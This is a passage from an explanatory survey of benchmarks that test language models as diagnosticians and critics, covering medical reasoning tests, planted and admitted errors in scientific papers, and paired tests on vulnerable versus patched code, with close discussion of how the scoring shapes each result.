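| −2 or −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, no change | 5 | 0.56 |
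| +1, somewhat more likely | 9 | 1.00 |
| +2, much more likely | 1 | 0.11 |

The panellists themselves would average 0.79 on this item. A model's score therefore means little without doctors' scores to compare it with.

In a 2025 study in the journal *NEJM AI*, McCoy and colleagues tested ten language models on 750 of these items, drawn from ten datasets. They compared the models' answers with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors training in a specialty) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained doctors). According to a summary, PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. Models built for reasoning matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

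Models trained to reason at length had no consistent advantage. GPT-4o, which has no such training, beat the reasoning model o1-preview by almost six points. GPT-4o had also beaten o1-preview in the team's earlier preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, which covered only four models.

The models, especially the reasoning models, chose the ends of the scale too often. They also changed their estimates when the new fact should have made no difference. McCoy concluded that advanced models often overrate trivial details, according to ICT&health's *AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*.

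The scoring heavily penalizes exaggeration. In the example above, +2 gets almost no credit even though it points in the same direction as the most popular answer, so some of the gap between models and doctors may come from models using the five-point scale poorly. An inability to answer "no change" would be more serious in a critic. A reviewer of the readmission study who learns that the team also rescaled its variables on all 400 patients should barely lower her opinion of the result, because that step hardly affects the study's score.

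Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *ER-Reason*, moved the method closer to hospital practice and later tested newer models. Emergency physicians wrote 787 items about 194 real patients, and the models received the facts in stages, as a doctor would. At each stage, a model rated how a new finding affected one diagnosis, then re-ranked all three to five candidate diagnoses. Two physicians rated the items independently, giving exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time, and a third settled their disagreements.

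Mehandru and colleagues measured agreement between the models and the physicians' final ratings with a weighted kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A one-step disagreement counts a quarter as much as one between −2 and +2. GPT-5.2 scored 0.677 and GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.676, so extra reasoning again made almost no difference.

The comparison with doctors is clearest for the final ranking of diagnoses, where the two physicians' rankings correlated at 0.766 with each other and GPT-5.2's correlated at 0.634 with the consensus. On this evidence, the newer models still fell short of emergency physicians, but they did not all share the overconfidence that McCoy found. Claude 4.5 Thinking gave 737 nonzero ratings and GPT-5.2 Thinking only 323, yet the two agreed with the physicians about equally well.

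Adding a physician's explanation of each new fact raised GPT-5.2 Thinking's accuracy on the final diagnosis from 70.1% to 85.6%. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models have enough medical knowledge but have difficulty applying it as evidence accumulates. They also acknowledge that an explanation can direct a model to the right answer. One of their example explanations describes pulmonary embolism as the least likely diagnosis, which nearly gives the model part of the ranking.

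The other argument, that early mistakes compound, is weaker. GPT-5.2 Thinking's accuracy fell from 73.7% at the first stage to 69.2% at the fifth, but only 78 of the 194 cases had a fifth stage, and those cases offered more diagnoses to choose from. When the model received all the evidence at once and had to give only an answer, it scored 61.9%.

### When one detail changes the diagnosis

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest medical counterpart to the paired tests described for the readmission study. It contains 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The two cases in each pair are almost identical, but they differ in one decisive piece of evidence, which changes the correct diagnosis.

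In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old smoker with a family history of collapsed lung has sudden, stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast pulse and low oxygen. In the original case, he has had a collapsed lung himself, and the correct answer is another collapsed lung. In the altered case, he has instead had a clot in a deep vein, and the correct answer is a pulmonary embolism. A model that relies on the general picture will give the same answer to both.

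Chen and colleagues' main measure, the bias trap rate, is the share of correctly diagnosed original cases for which the model repeats the same diagnosis on the altered version. For every 1,000 pairs, GPT-5 diagnosed about 543 originals correctly. On the altered versions of those cases, it repeated the original diagnosis about 282 times, gave the new correct one 158 times, and named some other disease 103 times. Its bias trap rate was 282 out of 543, or 52%.

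| Model | Original case right | Both cases right | Bias trap rate | Altered case right when original was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% | 29% |
| Lingshu-7B, a small medical model | 14.9% | 3.2% | 36.7% | 21% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models can be more susceptible, because they have learned the usual patterns so well that they overlook contrary evidence. The last column, calculated from their results, is evidence against this. GPT-5 has a higher bias trap rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the two were equally likely to get the altered case right after diagnosing the original correctly. When Claude was wrong, it named a third disease more often than GPT-5 did. Lingshu-7B has the lowest bias trap rate in the table but is clearly the worst at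 diagnosis, so a low rate is not a sign of expertise.

Chen and colleagues' choice of cases also makes the rates hard to interpret. They started from an existing dataset and kept only cases in which its estimated probabilities for the top two diagnoses were within half a percentage point of each other. The originals were therefore close calls, which helps explain why the best model got only 54% of them right. The rates also count only the originals that a model got right, which favours pairs whose shared details already lead the model towards the original diagnosis. Scoring each pair in the other direction too, starting from the altered cases that a model got right, would show how much this matters.

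Language models helped to make the test. They turned the records into patient narratives, picked out the decisive details and wrote the replacements. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also took the test, then vetted the results, and a pair stayed in if at least two of the three accepted the new diagnosis. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and found that 96.1% met their standards, so nonsensical cases are unlikely to explain the results. Some answers are still debatable. A past clot makes a pulmonary embolism much more likely, but it does not rule out a collapsed lung in a young smoker whose relatives have had one, and a careful doctor would consider both until a scan showed which it was.

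The published scores cover only models, so we can't tell from them whether a 52% bias trap rate is typical of a medical student, a specialist or neither. They also don't establish that familiarity caused the errors. Bilalić's chess experiments did establish this, by using a second, nearly identical board. *MedEinst* would need a third version of each case, without the misleading background, to test whether the model can diagnose the embolism when nothing suggests a collapsed lung.

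Bilalić's chess positions would make a cleaner test of language models, since a chess program can check every answer. A tester could compare how often a model finds the short win when the famous pattern also works and when it doesn't. The positions should be new, because the originals appear in published papers that may be in the model's training data. Chase and Simon's random boards could also show how heavily a model relies on familiar arrangements, although a drop in performance on them would not mean the model is a novice.

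Chen and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning. In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5 never mentioned the decisive detail. In the rest, it mentioned the detail but analysed it too little or explained it away. A critic could similarly quote a sentence that contains a flaw without identifying the flaw.

Some of this failure seems to come from models not checking their diagnoses. Chen and colleagues built a procedure that makes a model list the patient's findings, look up evidence that separates the candidate diagnoses, and ask what else should be present if each diagnosis were true. With this procedure, the open model Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the original cases rose from 40% to 55%, and its bias trap rate fell from 43% to 38%. Adding lessons from 853 practice cases raised accuracy to 69% and lowered the bias trap rate to 34%. Even then, the model got both cases right in only 24%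 of pairs.

A related test, M-ARC, consists of medical questions meant to expose inflexible reasoning. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on M-ARC and other medical benchmarks. The models averaged 36.8% on M-ARC, although many of them were small.

Warner and colleagues also shuffled the order of the answer options, a surface feature of the test. Grok 4's scores on M-ARC then varied by 11 percentage points between runs, compared with 2 points when the order stayed the same. Scores for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied by 5 points with shuffling and 2 or 3 without. Wording and layout therefore still had some influence on strong models, but far less on some than on others.

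### Diagnosis compared with doctors

Models look much better when the task is simply to diagnose a patient. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2026) compared o1-preview with physicians. The study involved six kinds of task and hundreds of physicians, according to *“Thinking” AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data*. One task was to rank possible diagnoses for 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

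The most realistic part used the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency room. According to Narang (2026) in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, o1-preview and attending physicians gave second opinions when each patient arrived, after the first contact with a doctor, and on admission. Two other doctors graded the opinions without knowing which came from the model. The model matched or beat the physicians at every point, and its lead was widest on arrival, when it had the least information.

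The result that drew the most attention, in which the model scored 89% on treatment decisions and physicians scored 34%, is less secure. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the commentator allenlimd objects that the scoring awarded points for 22 possible items and deducted none for unnecessary or wrong tests. A model can collect most of the points by listing everything, but a doctor who writes down only what she would do cannot. In the terms used for critics, the score measured recall but not precision. The objection does not apply to the emergency-room comparison, which graded diagnoses instead of treatment plans.

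*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 published cases, step by step from the first list of possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis) to tests, final diagnosis and treatment. Mass General Brigham's press release on the study, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, reports that the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed on more than 80% of the differentials. Rao and colleagues argue that models settle on one answer too early, while doctors keep several possibilities open.

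The 80% figure depends heavily on the scoring. Each question asked the model to select every correct option, and Rao and colleagues counted the answer as a failure if the model missed a correct option or added a wrong one. A model that judged each of 12 options correctly 85% of the time, independently, would get the whole question right only 14% of the time. In Rao and colleagues' regression, accuracy was 21 percentage points lower on differentials than on final diagnoses, which is a real weakness but a much smaller one than the failure rates suggest. They also left the models' optional reasoning settings off.

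Brodeur and colleagues found the model's biggest lead over physicians at the start of a case, which is also where Rao and colleagues found the models' worst results. Both findings can be true because Rao and colleagues compared the models with an answer key, not with doctors. Early diagnosis is hard for everyone, so a model can miss much of an ideal list and still do better than a physician working from the same few facts.

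Later models have not closed the gap everywhere. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 study of an exam in prenatal diagnosis, found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored perfectly on questions that asked them to match related items. On questions that described a patient and required combining several findings, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the chief physician on the same exam. One would expect this difference if models recall associations better than they weigh them, but a comparison with one senior doctor can't show how specialists in general would do.

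### Why diagnosis is a different task from criticism

Diagnosing a patient differs from finding a flaw in someone's work. The author of a paper has tried to make every step look sound, whereas nobody has arranged a patient's symptoms to support a conclusion. Nearly every patient in these tests has something wrong, so a model rarely has to answer that nothing is wrong, as a critic often must. The 49 diagnoses in *MedEinst* therefore cannot test for the kind of false alarm a critic raises when it reports a leak in the repaired readmission study.

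AI models may be better at judging a proposed diagnosis than at producing one. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro vetted the *MedEinst* pairs by reviewing each altered case together with its new diagnosis. At least two of the three accepted that diagnosis for every pair that Chen and colleagues kept. When each model diagnosed the same pairs on its own, none got both cases right more than 16% of the time. Better judgment would be encouraging for their use as critics, but the models may also approve too readily of whatever they are shown.

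To separate these explanations, a test could present the altered case with the original diagnosis, which is now wrong, and ask the model whether that diagnosis is right. A model that approves both diagnoses is just agreeing, while one that rejects only the mistaken diagnosis has found an error. Adam Rodman, one of the physicians behind the *Science* study, told Narang that the most obvious use of these models is to notice when a doctor is heading in the wrong direction. A high score for diagnosing patients unaided is only indirect evidence that a model can do this critic's job.

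## Experiments with planted and known errors

To measure how many flaws a critic misses, a tester needs works whose flaws are already known. The tester can plant errors in a sound work or collect works whose authors have admitted a mistake. The critic then reports what is wrong with each work, and the tester counts how many of the known errors it found. Unlike most of the medical tests in the last section, these experiments test a model on a critic's actual job.

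### How many errors human reviewers find

Medical journals ran such experiments on human reviewers long before anyone tried them on language models. In *Who reviews the reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) gave peer reviewers an invented manuscript containing deliberate errors. The reviewers missed two-thirds of the major errors, and 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another 1998 experiment, described in *The Peer Review Process*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer spotted more than five.

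*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) tested 607 reviewers from the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Each reviewer received the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. Some reviewers had training between papers, in person or from a self-taught package, but it made little difference.

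Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, where something other than chance influenced which patients got the treatment. This is a flaw in deep structure because it determines whether the trial can show anything about the treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection named it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Some who recommended rejection may have stopped looking once they had a good enough reason, but that can't explain most of the misses, because the other reviewers found even fewer errors.

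Qualified human reviewers therefore normally miss most of the flaws in a paper, so doing the same doesn't show that an AI critic is a novice. The comparison is rough, because journals ask reviewers for an overall judgment and reviewers fit the work around their jobs, while in most of the tests below the model's instructions are to list every error it can find.

### Errors that authors have admitted

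In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a test called SPOT from real errors. They searched PubPeer, a website where readers post concerns about published papers, and a collection of withdrawn preprints. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it and a reader could see it in the paper itself. SPOT contains 83 papers from ten fields with 91 errors, 32 of which led to a retraction and the rest to a published correction. Models received the full text and images and listed the errors they found, with the location of each. A reported error counted as a hit only if both its location and its description matched a known error.

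In May 2025, the best model was OpenAI's o3, which found 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1%, and no other model found more than about 6%. Pooling four runs raised o3's share to 37.8%, so it often missed an error on one run that it caught on another.

The errors that o3 found do not look like the ones a novice would find. Over four runs, it found 62.6% of the mistakes in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, found 44.4% of the duplicated figures and almost none of the mathematical mistakes. Noticing a duplicated figure takes good eyesight and hardly any scientific knowledge, so o3 did best on the errors that take the most understanding to find. Its failure on figures probably reflects how it processes images more than how it judges research.

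In a paper on porous materials, o3 falsely reported a contradiction because the paper gave an optimal acid concentration of 0.006 to 0.016 moles per litre but used 0.2 in all its experiments. The larger number is the concentration of the acid before it goes into the mixture, and the smaller range is the concentration in the final mixture. A chemist following the procedure would see that the acid gets diluted. The model compared two numbers because they had the same label, much as Chi's novices grouped problems because they mentioned a ramp. In a mathematics paper that its authors had withdrawn because of a gap in the central argument, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro objected only to the one section that the gap did not affect.

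Newer models do much better on at least part of SPOT. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested models on the 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single reading. Google's tool, which runs on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). It divides a paper into segments, uses more computation on the difficult ones, then merges the reports and removes duplicates.

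Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with o3's 21.1%, which makes the progress look larger than it was. That score covers every type of error in SPOT, including those in figures that o3 could not handle. They also used a more lenient grader, as they acknowledge, and did not report false alarms for this test. The retraction notices had been public for a year or more by then, so the newer model may have learned from some of them. Even so, it missed 3 of 29 proof errors, while most models a year earlier failed almost completely.

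### Errors planted to break a claim

Admitted errors are scarce, so most testers plant their own. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) automated this, starting with 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. A language model, either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, listed each paper's main claims and rewrote passages so that one claim no longer held. The same model then discarded errors that seemed too easy. A fresh copy of the model searched the altered paper, and the researchers threw out every error it found. That left 713 paper-error pairs.

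Five models each returned up to ten suspicious passages per paper, ranked by importance. In November 2025, GPT-5 included the planted error in its list in 39.1% of cases, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 in 35.2%, Grok 4 in 23.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 21.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 19.8%. These scores are low partly by design, since the filter removed the errors a strong model could find.

The rankings bear more directly on expertise. Every planted error undermines one of the paper's main claims, so a critic going by structure should usually rank it near the top. GPT-5 ranked it first in only 9.0% of cases, less than a quarter of those where it found the error. It typically returned nine passages, so a random order would have put a found error first about one time in nine. Its ranking was better than chance but far from reliable. Some of these papers may contain genuine mistakes that deserved a higher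 rank, but most of the papers probably don't.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) found better judgment about which errors matter. In *To Err Is Human*, they asked a checker built on GPT-5 to mark the mistakes that could change a paper's results or mislead its readers. Among 263 mistakes that people had confirmed, the checker marked 76 as serious and the people marked 86, and both marked 62 of the same mistakes. Sorting mistakes into serious and minor is easier than ranking them, and the checker only had to sort mistakes it had already found.

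Scores from 2026 are higher. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), Nguyen, Hao and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. Their best system was OpenAIReview, an open-source program that reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary. With GPT-5.5, it found 71.6% of the errors. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 new preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning.

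| Study | Date | Listed errors | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues | 2008 | 27 major errors planted in three medical papers | Human reviewers, 29% to 33% per paper on average |
| Son and colleagues | May 2025 | 91 admitted errors, ten fields | o3, 21.1% |
| Xi and colleagues | November 2025 | 713 planted errors, machine learning | GPT-5, 39.1% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | December 2025 | 90 planted errors, machine learning | GPT-5 checker, 60.0% |
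| Nguyen and colleagues | June 2026 | Planted errors, eight fields | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview, 71.6% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | June 2026 | 29 admitted errors in proofs and equations | Google's tool, 89.7% |
| Litvak | 2026 (best model run in June) | 100 planted errors, psychology | GPT-5.5, 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | November 2026 | 177 planted errors, astrophysics | Skepthical, their own system, 70.6% |
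| Zubeldia and colleagues | November 2026 | 180 planted errors, machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, 81.1% |

The table tracks progress only roughly, because each tester decides how hard the errors are. Litvak discarded his first set because models caught nearly everything, and he made the second set harder by deleting information from the papers. Comparisons on the same errors are more reliable, and they show that results depend heavily on the model. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to ask three leading models for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Claims about what "AI critics" can find are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model and its instructions.

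### Why precision ranges from 6% to 83%

Bianchi and colleagues built a checker that uses GPT-5 twice, first to list objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and then to reread the list and remove false alarms. They ran it on 60 published machine-learning papers, examined all 316 mistakes it reported by hand, and confirmed that 263 were real, a precision of 83.2%. About seven months earlier, o3 had a precision of 6.1% on SPOT.

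Much of the difference comes from how the two studies define a false alarm. Son and colleagues treated their list of errors as complete and counted every other report as wrong, even if it described a real mistake. Papers in SPOT have an average of 1.1 listed errors. A critic that reported one listed error and four unlisted real ones would have a precision of 20%. Bianchi and colleagues checked whether each report described a real mistake, so their checker got credit for mistakes that nobody had recorded before.

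But the scoring rule can't explain the whole gap. o3's recall of 21.1% means that it found about 19 of the 91 errors, and its precision of 6.1% implies that it made roughly 315 reports. For its precision to reach 83%, about 243 of the 296 reports that matched no listed error would have to be correct. When experts checked the reports of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a few withdrawn papers, they found only one genuine unlisted error, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres. That sample is too small to be conclusive, but it makes it unlikely that o3 was usually right.

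Other differences favoured the GPT-5 checker. It used a newer model and a second pass to remove its own mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues counted wrong cross-references and other small slips as real mistakes, whereas SPOT lists only errors that led to a correction or retraction. They also drew their 60 papers from those in which the checker had already flagged something potentially serious, and they judged its reports themselves. Both choices could raise the measured precision.

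*Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) proposes that testers distinguish four outcomes: finding the planted error, finding a different real error, objecting to a correct step, and missing the planted error. Automated scoring usually treats finding a different real error the same as objecting to a correct step. This most penalizes critics that understand the subject, because they are the most likely to find errors the tester did not know about.

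Zubeldia and colleagues came closer to this standard. They ran each critic on clean copies of the papers and used a panel of language models, computer algebra and other automatic checks to decide which objections were clearly false. For most systems, fewer than 10% were. But when the leading systems' results were pooled, the rate rose from 3% for general objections to 30% for objections to mathematics in the astrophysics papers and 67% for those in the machine-learning papers. Critics that are good at finding mathematical errors can still be wrong most of the time when they object to mathematics in a sound paper.

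### Which errors critics miss

AI critics' results by type of error do not closely match those of novices, who would be expected to catch errors that anyone could check and miss those that require knowledge of the field.

| Test | Critic | Errors found, by type |
|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | GPT-5 checker | Formulas 66.7%, tables and figures 61.9%, text 55.9%, cross-references 53.8% |
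| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 in OpenAIReview | Experiments 85.2%, claims 83.3%, reasoning 70.0%, small edits to formulas 47.3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | Numbers 79.5%, mathematics 75.6%, general 72.7%, citations 18.2% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | Numbers 91.1%, mathematics 91.1%, general 84.4%, citations 57.8% |

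In the first test, the GPT-5 checker did best on formula errors and worst on cross-reference errors, such as a sentence that points to the wrong table. Anyone can check a cross-reference without knowing the subject. But the differences are small, and the 90 errors are split into four categories of around two dozen each, so each score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The categories also group errors by location rather than by the expertise needed to find them. Some of the formula errors that Bianchi and colleagues planted were typos, while others required advanced mathematics.

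Nguyen and colleagues found the reverse for formulas. Their system caught most of the flawed experiments and false claims but fewer than half of the small edits to formulas, such as a flipped sign or a changed index. They call these edits "surface" errors because a reader can catch them within a single equation, but they are not surface features in the sense used here, because a reader who does not follow the derivation cannot tell a wrong sign from a right one. Some of the edits may not have been errors. When they checked 40 planted errors of all types by hand, they judged 33 valid, and the doubtful ones were mostly changed numbers and altered empirical claims.

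Compared with having GPT-5.5 read the whole paper in one go, OpenAIReview's running summary raised the share of flawed experiments found from 67.0% to 85.2%. The share of formula edits found barely changed, from 45.8% to 47.3%. Errors in experiments and claims often depend on something stated many pages earlier. GPT-5.5 could evidently recognise these errors, but missed some when it read the whole paper at once.

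Citation errors provide the best evidence that AI critics miss flaws because they lack knowledge. Zubeldia and colleagues altered statements about other papers, for example by reversing a cited conclusion. GPT-5.5 caught 18.2% of these errors in astrophysics and 57.8% in machine learning. More of the machine-learning errors were easy to spot with general knowledge of the field, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper. But the models also caught more of the machine-learning errors that a reader would normally have to look up, so the researchers conclude that the models have more knowledge of the machine-learning literature. Their own system, which has to read each cited paper, scored about the same in both fields, at 46.7% and 53.3%.

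Broad knowledge can also let a critic catch errors that a careful human might accept. One published paper described a dataset of 30 million pairs of words or phrases, and the GPT-5 checker objected that the dataset has only about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so the figure must have come from its training. A specialist might catch the same error, but catching it depends on recalling a fact, not on following an argument. A model with many such facts about machine learning and few about astrophysics will look like an expert in the first field and a newcomer in the second, much as a physician's success on one case is a poor predictor of success on the next.

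Litvak found a different weakness, in detecting omissions. Together, the systems he tested found 93 of his 100 errors, and all seven they missed were omissions. In one paper, he had deleted the statements that the study was preregistered (that its authors had recorded their plan in advance) and that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. No system pointed out that they were missing. The absence of a standard statement is a surface feature that a student with a checklist could have noticed. AI critics therefore miss some flaws that take no expertise to find, while catching others that most reviewers would struggle with.

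### Checking mathematics and solving problems

Mathematics allows a finer test, because a tester can mark each step of a solution as right or wrong. *ProcessBench*, which researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team released in December 2024, contains 3,400 solutions to problems, most of them at competition level. The critic has to name the first wrong step or say that there is none. Some of the solutions are sound, so a critic that objects to everything does not score well. *Hard2Verify*, from October 2025, uses harder and more open-ended problems, with solutions by leading models of the time. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the steps. As critics, most open models did worse than the leading closed ones.

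The nearest evidence from 2026 is the result on SPOT's proof errors, which also shows how a critic can check a proof without redoing it. One paper made a false claim about linear maps between certain infinite-dimensional spaces. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the claim in a single reading, but Google's tool constructed a counterexample, which invalidated the paper's main theorem. Mathematicians who doubt a claim often try to construct a counterexample too. Doing so requires understanding the claim, but not being able to prove the theorem.

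For oversight, it matters whether a model can catch errors in problems that it cannot solve. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) examined this in language models that grade answers to questions. The models graded much less reliably when they could not answer the question themselves. Correct answers written by people helped so much that a small model given good reference answers agreed with human experts more than a stronger model given machine-written ones.

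A likely reason is that a grader often works out its own answer and compares it with the author's. It approves a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake as the author, and rejects a right one if it makes a mistake the author didn't. This could also explain many of the false objections to mathematics that Zubeldia and colleagues found. An expert who got a different result would usually look for the line where the two derivations diverge, and might find that the mistake was her own.

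However, a model that can recognise an error may still fail to find it. The filter in *FLAWS* tested this incidentally. Each model had written the planted errors itself and explained why they were errors. A fresh copy of the same model then searched the altered paper, told only that someone had broken one of its claims. GPT-5 missed 632 of 1,358 errors (47%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 1,560 of 2,971 (53%). Some of these misses may come from the strict text matching that Xi and colleagues used at this stage. Still, the models evidently had the knowledge to produce and explain many of the errors they missed.

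Instructions make a large difference for the same reason. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 2.4% of the mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers when given the one-sentence request for a referee report and 45.2% when given detailed instructions on what to check, though the instructions did not teach it any mathematics. Claude Opus 4.7, working as a coding agent, wrote 21 scripts to check the papers when it had the detailed instructions and none when it had the short request. The undergraduates who checked proofs for Selden and Selden also improved just by going over the proofs again. A low score on a planted-error test may mean that the critic did not look for errors, so a fair test of its ability has to tell it to look for them.

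### What a hit does and does not establish

High recall on planted errors shows that a critic is not only making stock complaints, because a critic that did so would almost never name the error a tester had planted. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model that its developers trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences, found 1.7% of the machine-learning errors and 1.1% of the astrophysics errors in the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues. Its small size may partly explain why it missed so many errors, though it could still write fluent reviews. The leading models of 2026 are clearly doing more than making stock complaints.

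A hit does not show whether the critic understood the error or reacted to a familiar phrase, such as "all 400 patients" in the readmission study. Xi and colleagues counted a hit whenever the critic returned the right passage, even if it chose the passage for the wrong reason. Nguyen and colleagues also required an explanation that matched the planted error. That is better, but a critic can still attach a correct textbook explanation to a familiar phrase. Testing the critic on a clean copy that keeps the phrase, like the repaired readmission study, would expose this. Some of the paired tests on program code in the next section use the same method.

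A planted error can also be easier to find because it conflicts with the rest of the paper. An author who makes an honest mistake usually repeats it throughout, so the abstract, methods and results agree, while a tester may change only one passage. If a tester changes the methods section of the readmission study to say that the team chose its variables on all 400 patients, but the abstract still describes a test on "patients the model had never seen", a critic can find the leak by noticing the contradiction, without knowing why leakage matters. Some of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted were contradictions of this kind, such as an abstract that conflicts with the body of the paper.

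Nguyen and colleagues used one language model to write their errors and another to screen them, and they warn that such errors may be skewed towards mistakes that language models detect easily. If so, the system's recall of 71.6% could overstate its ability to find the errors that matter to human experts. The altered sentences may also differ in style from the surrounding text. In addition, the original paper may have been in a critic's training data, which could help it detect a changed number. Zubeldia and colleagues guarded against this by using papers that appeared after the models' training data ended, but Bianchi and colleagues planted their errors in papers that had been public for some time.

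*Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* suggests removing the most useful of these traces by planting errors that are algebraically consistent but physically wrong. A tester could apply a formula outside the conditions where it holds and carry the result through every later equation, table and conclusion. The paper would then be internally consistent, and a critic could find the error only by knowing, as Chi's experts did, when a formula applies. For the readmission study, the tester would rewrite the abstract, methods and discussion so that they all openly treat the screening of all 400 patients as a normal first step.

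## Experiments that change the flaw or the wording, but not both

Paired tests are the most direct way to find out whether a critic relies on surface features or deep structure, because the tester changes either the flaw or the wording and leaves the other alone. A critic that relies on deep structure should drop its objection when the tester removes the flaw and keep it when only the wording changes, as with the three versions of the readmission study.

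Most paired tests of critics use program code, because suitable pairs already exist. When programmers fix a security bug, they usually keep the old version of the function (a block of code that does one job), which may differ from the new version by only a line or two.

### How to read a paired score

Suppose a critic flags 80% of flawed functions and 75% of repaired ones. Its recall of 80% looks good, but it barely tells the two apart. If it sees equal numbers of each, only 52% of its reports are correct, and flagging functions at random would give 50%. If its two verdicts on a pair are independent, the results look like this:

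| Outcome | Calculation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the flawed version, clears the repaired one (both right) | 0.80 × 0.25 | 20% |
| Flags both | 0.80 × 0.75 | 60% |
| Clears both | 0.20 × 0.25 | 5% |
| Clears the flawed version, flags the repaired one (both wrong) | 0.20 × 0.75 | 15% |

The critic gets both versions right in only 20% of pairs, while tossing a coin for each version would get 25%. However, a critic that flags most functions can score lower than a coin toss even if it notices some repairs. Flagging functions at random with probability p, regardless of the code, gets both versions right in p(1 − p) of pairs, which is 25% when p is one half but only 9% when p is 90%.

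*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting the pairs that a critic gets exactly backwards. The result, called the net score, is 20 − 15 = 5 points for the invented critic and zero for a coin. It also equals recall minus the false-alarm rate on repaired code (80 − 75), because pairs in which the critic flags both versions count towards both rates and cancel out.

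This holds even when the verdicts are not independent. In practice they rarely are, because the two versions share almost all their text. If the invented critic never got a pair backwards, it would get only 5% of pairs right, and its net score would still be 5.

F1, a common summary measure, hides the problem because it combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean. The invented critic's F1 is 63%, and a critic that flagged every function would get 67%.

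### Training small models to find security bugs

Language models did poorly on early paired tests. In 2024, Risse and Böhme showed that the leading detectors of the time relied on features unrelated to the bug, including variable names and code that never runs, and could not distinguish vulnerable functions from patched ones (recounted in Liu and Gao, 2026, *Trusting the Tool*). Ding and colleagues then built PrimeVul, a cleaner collection of C and C++ functions, and gave a model credit only if it classified both versions in a pair correctly. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, got 12.9% of pairs right.

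Many developers have since tried fine-tuning, which means training a model further on labelled examples. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this teaches a model what makes code vulnerable. Its test, TrapEval, uses two datasets drawn from PrimeVul and two other collections. Both contain the same 24,747 flawed functions, but one adds 19,418 patched versions and the other adds the same number of unrelated sound functions. If a model does well on one dataset and badly on the other, the difference must come from the choice of sound code.

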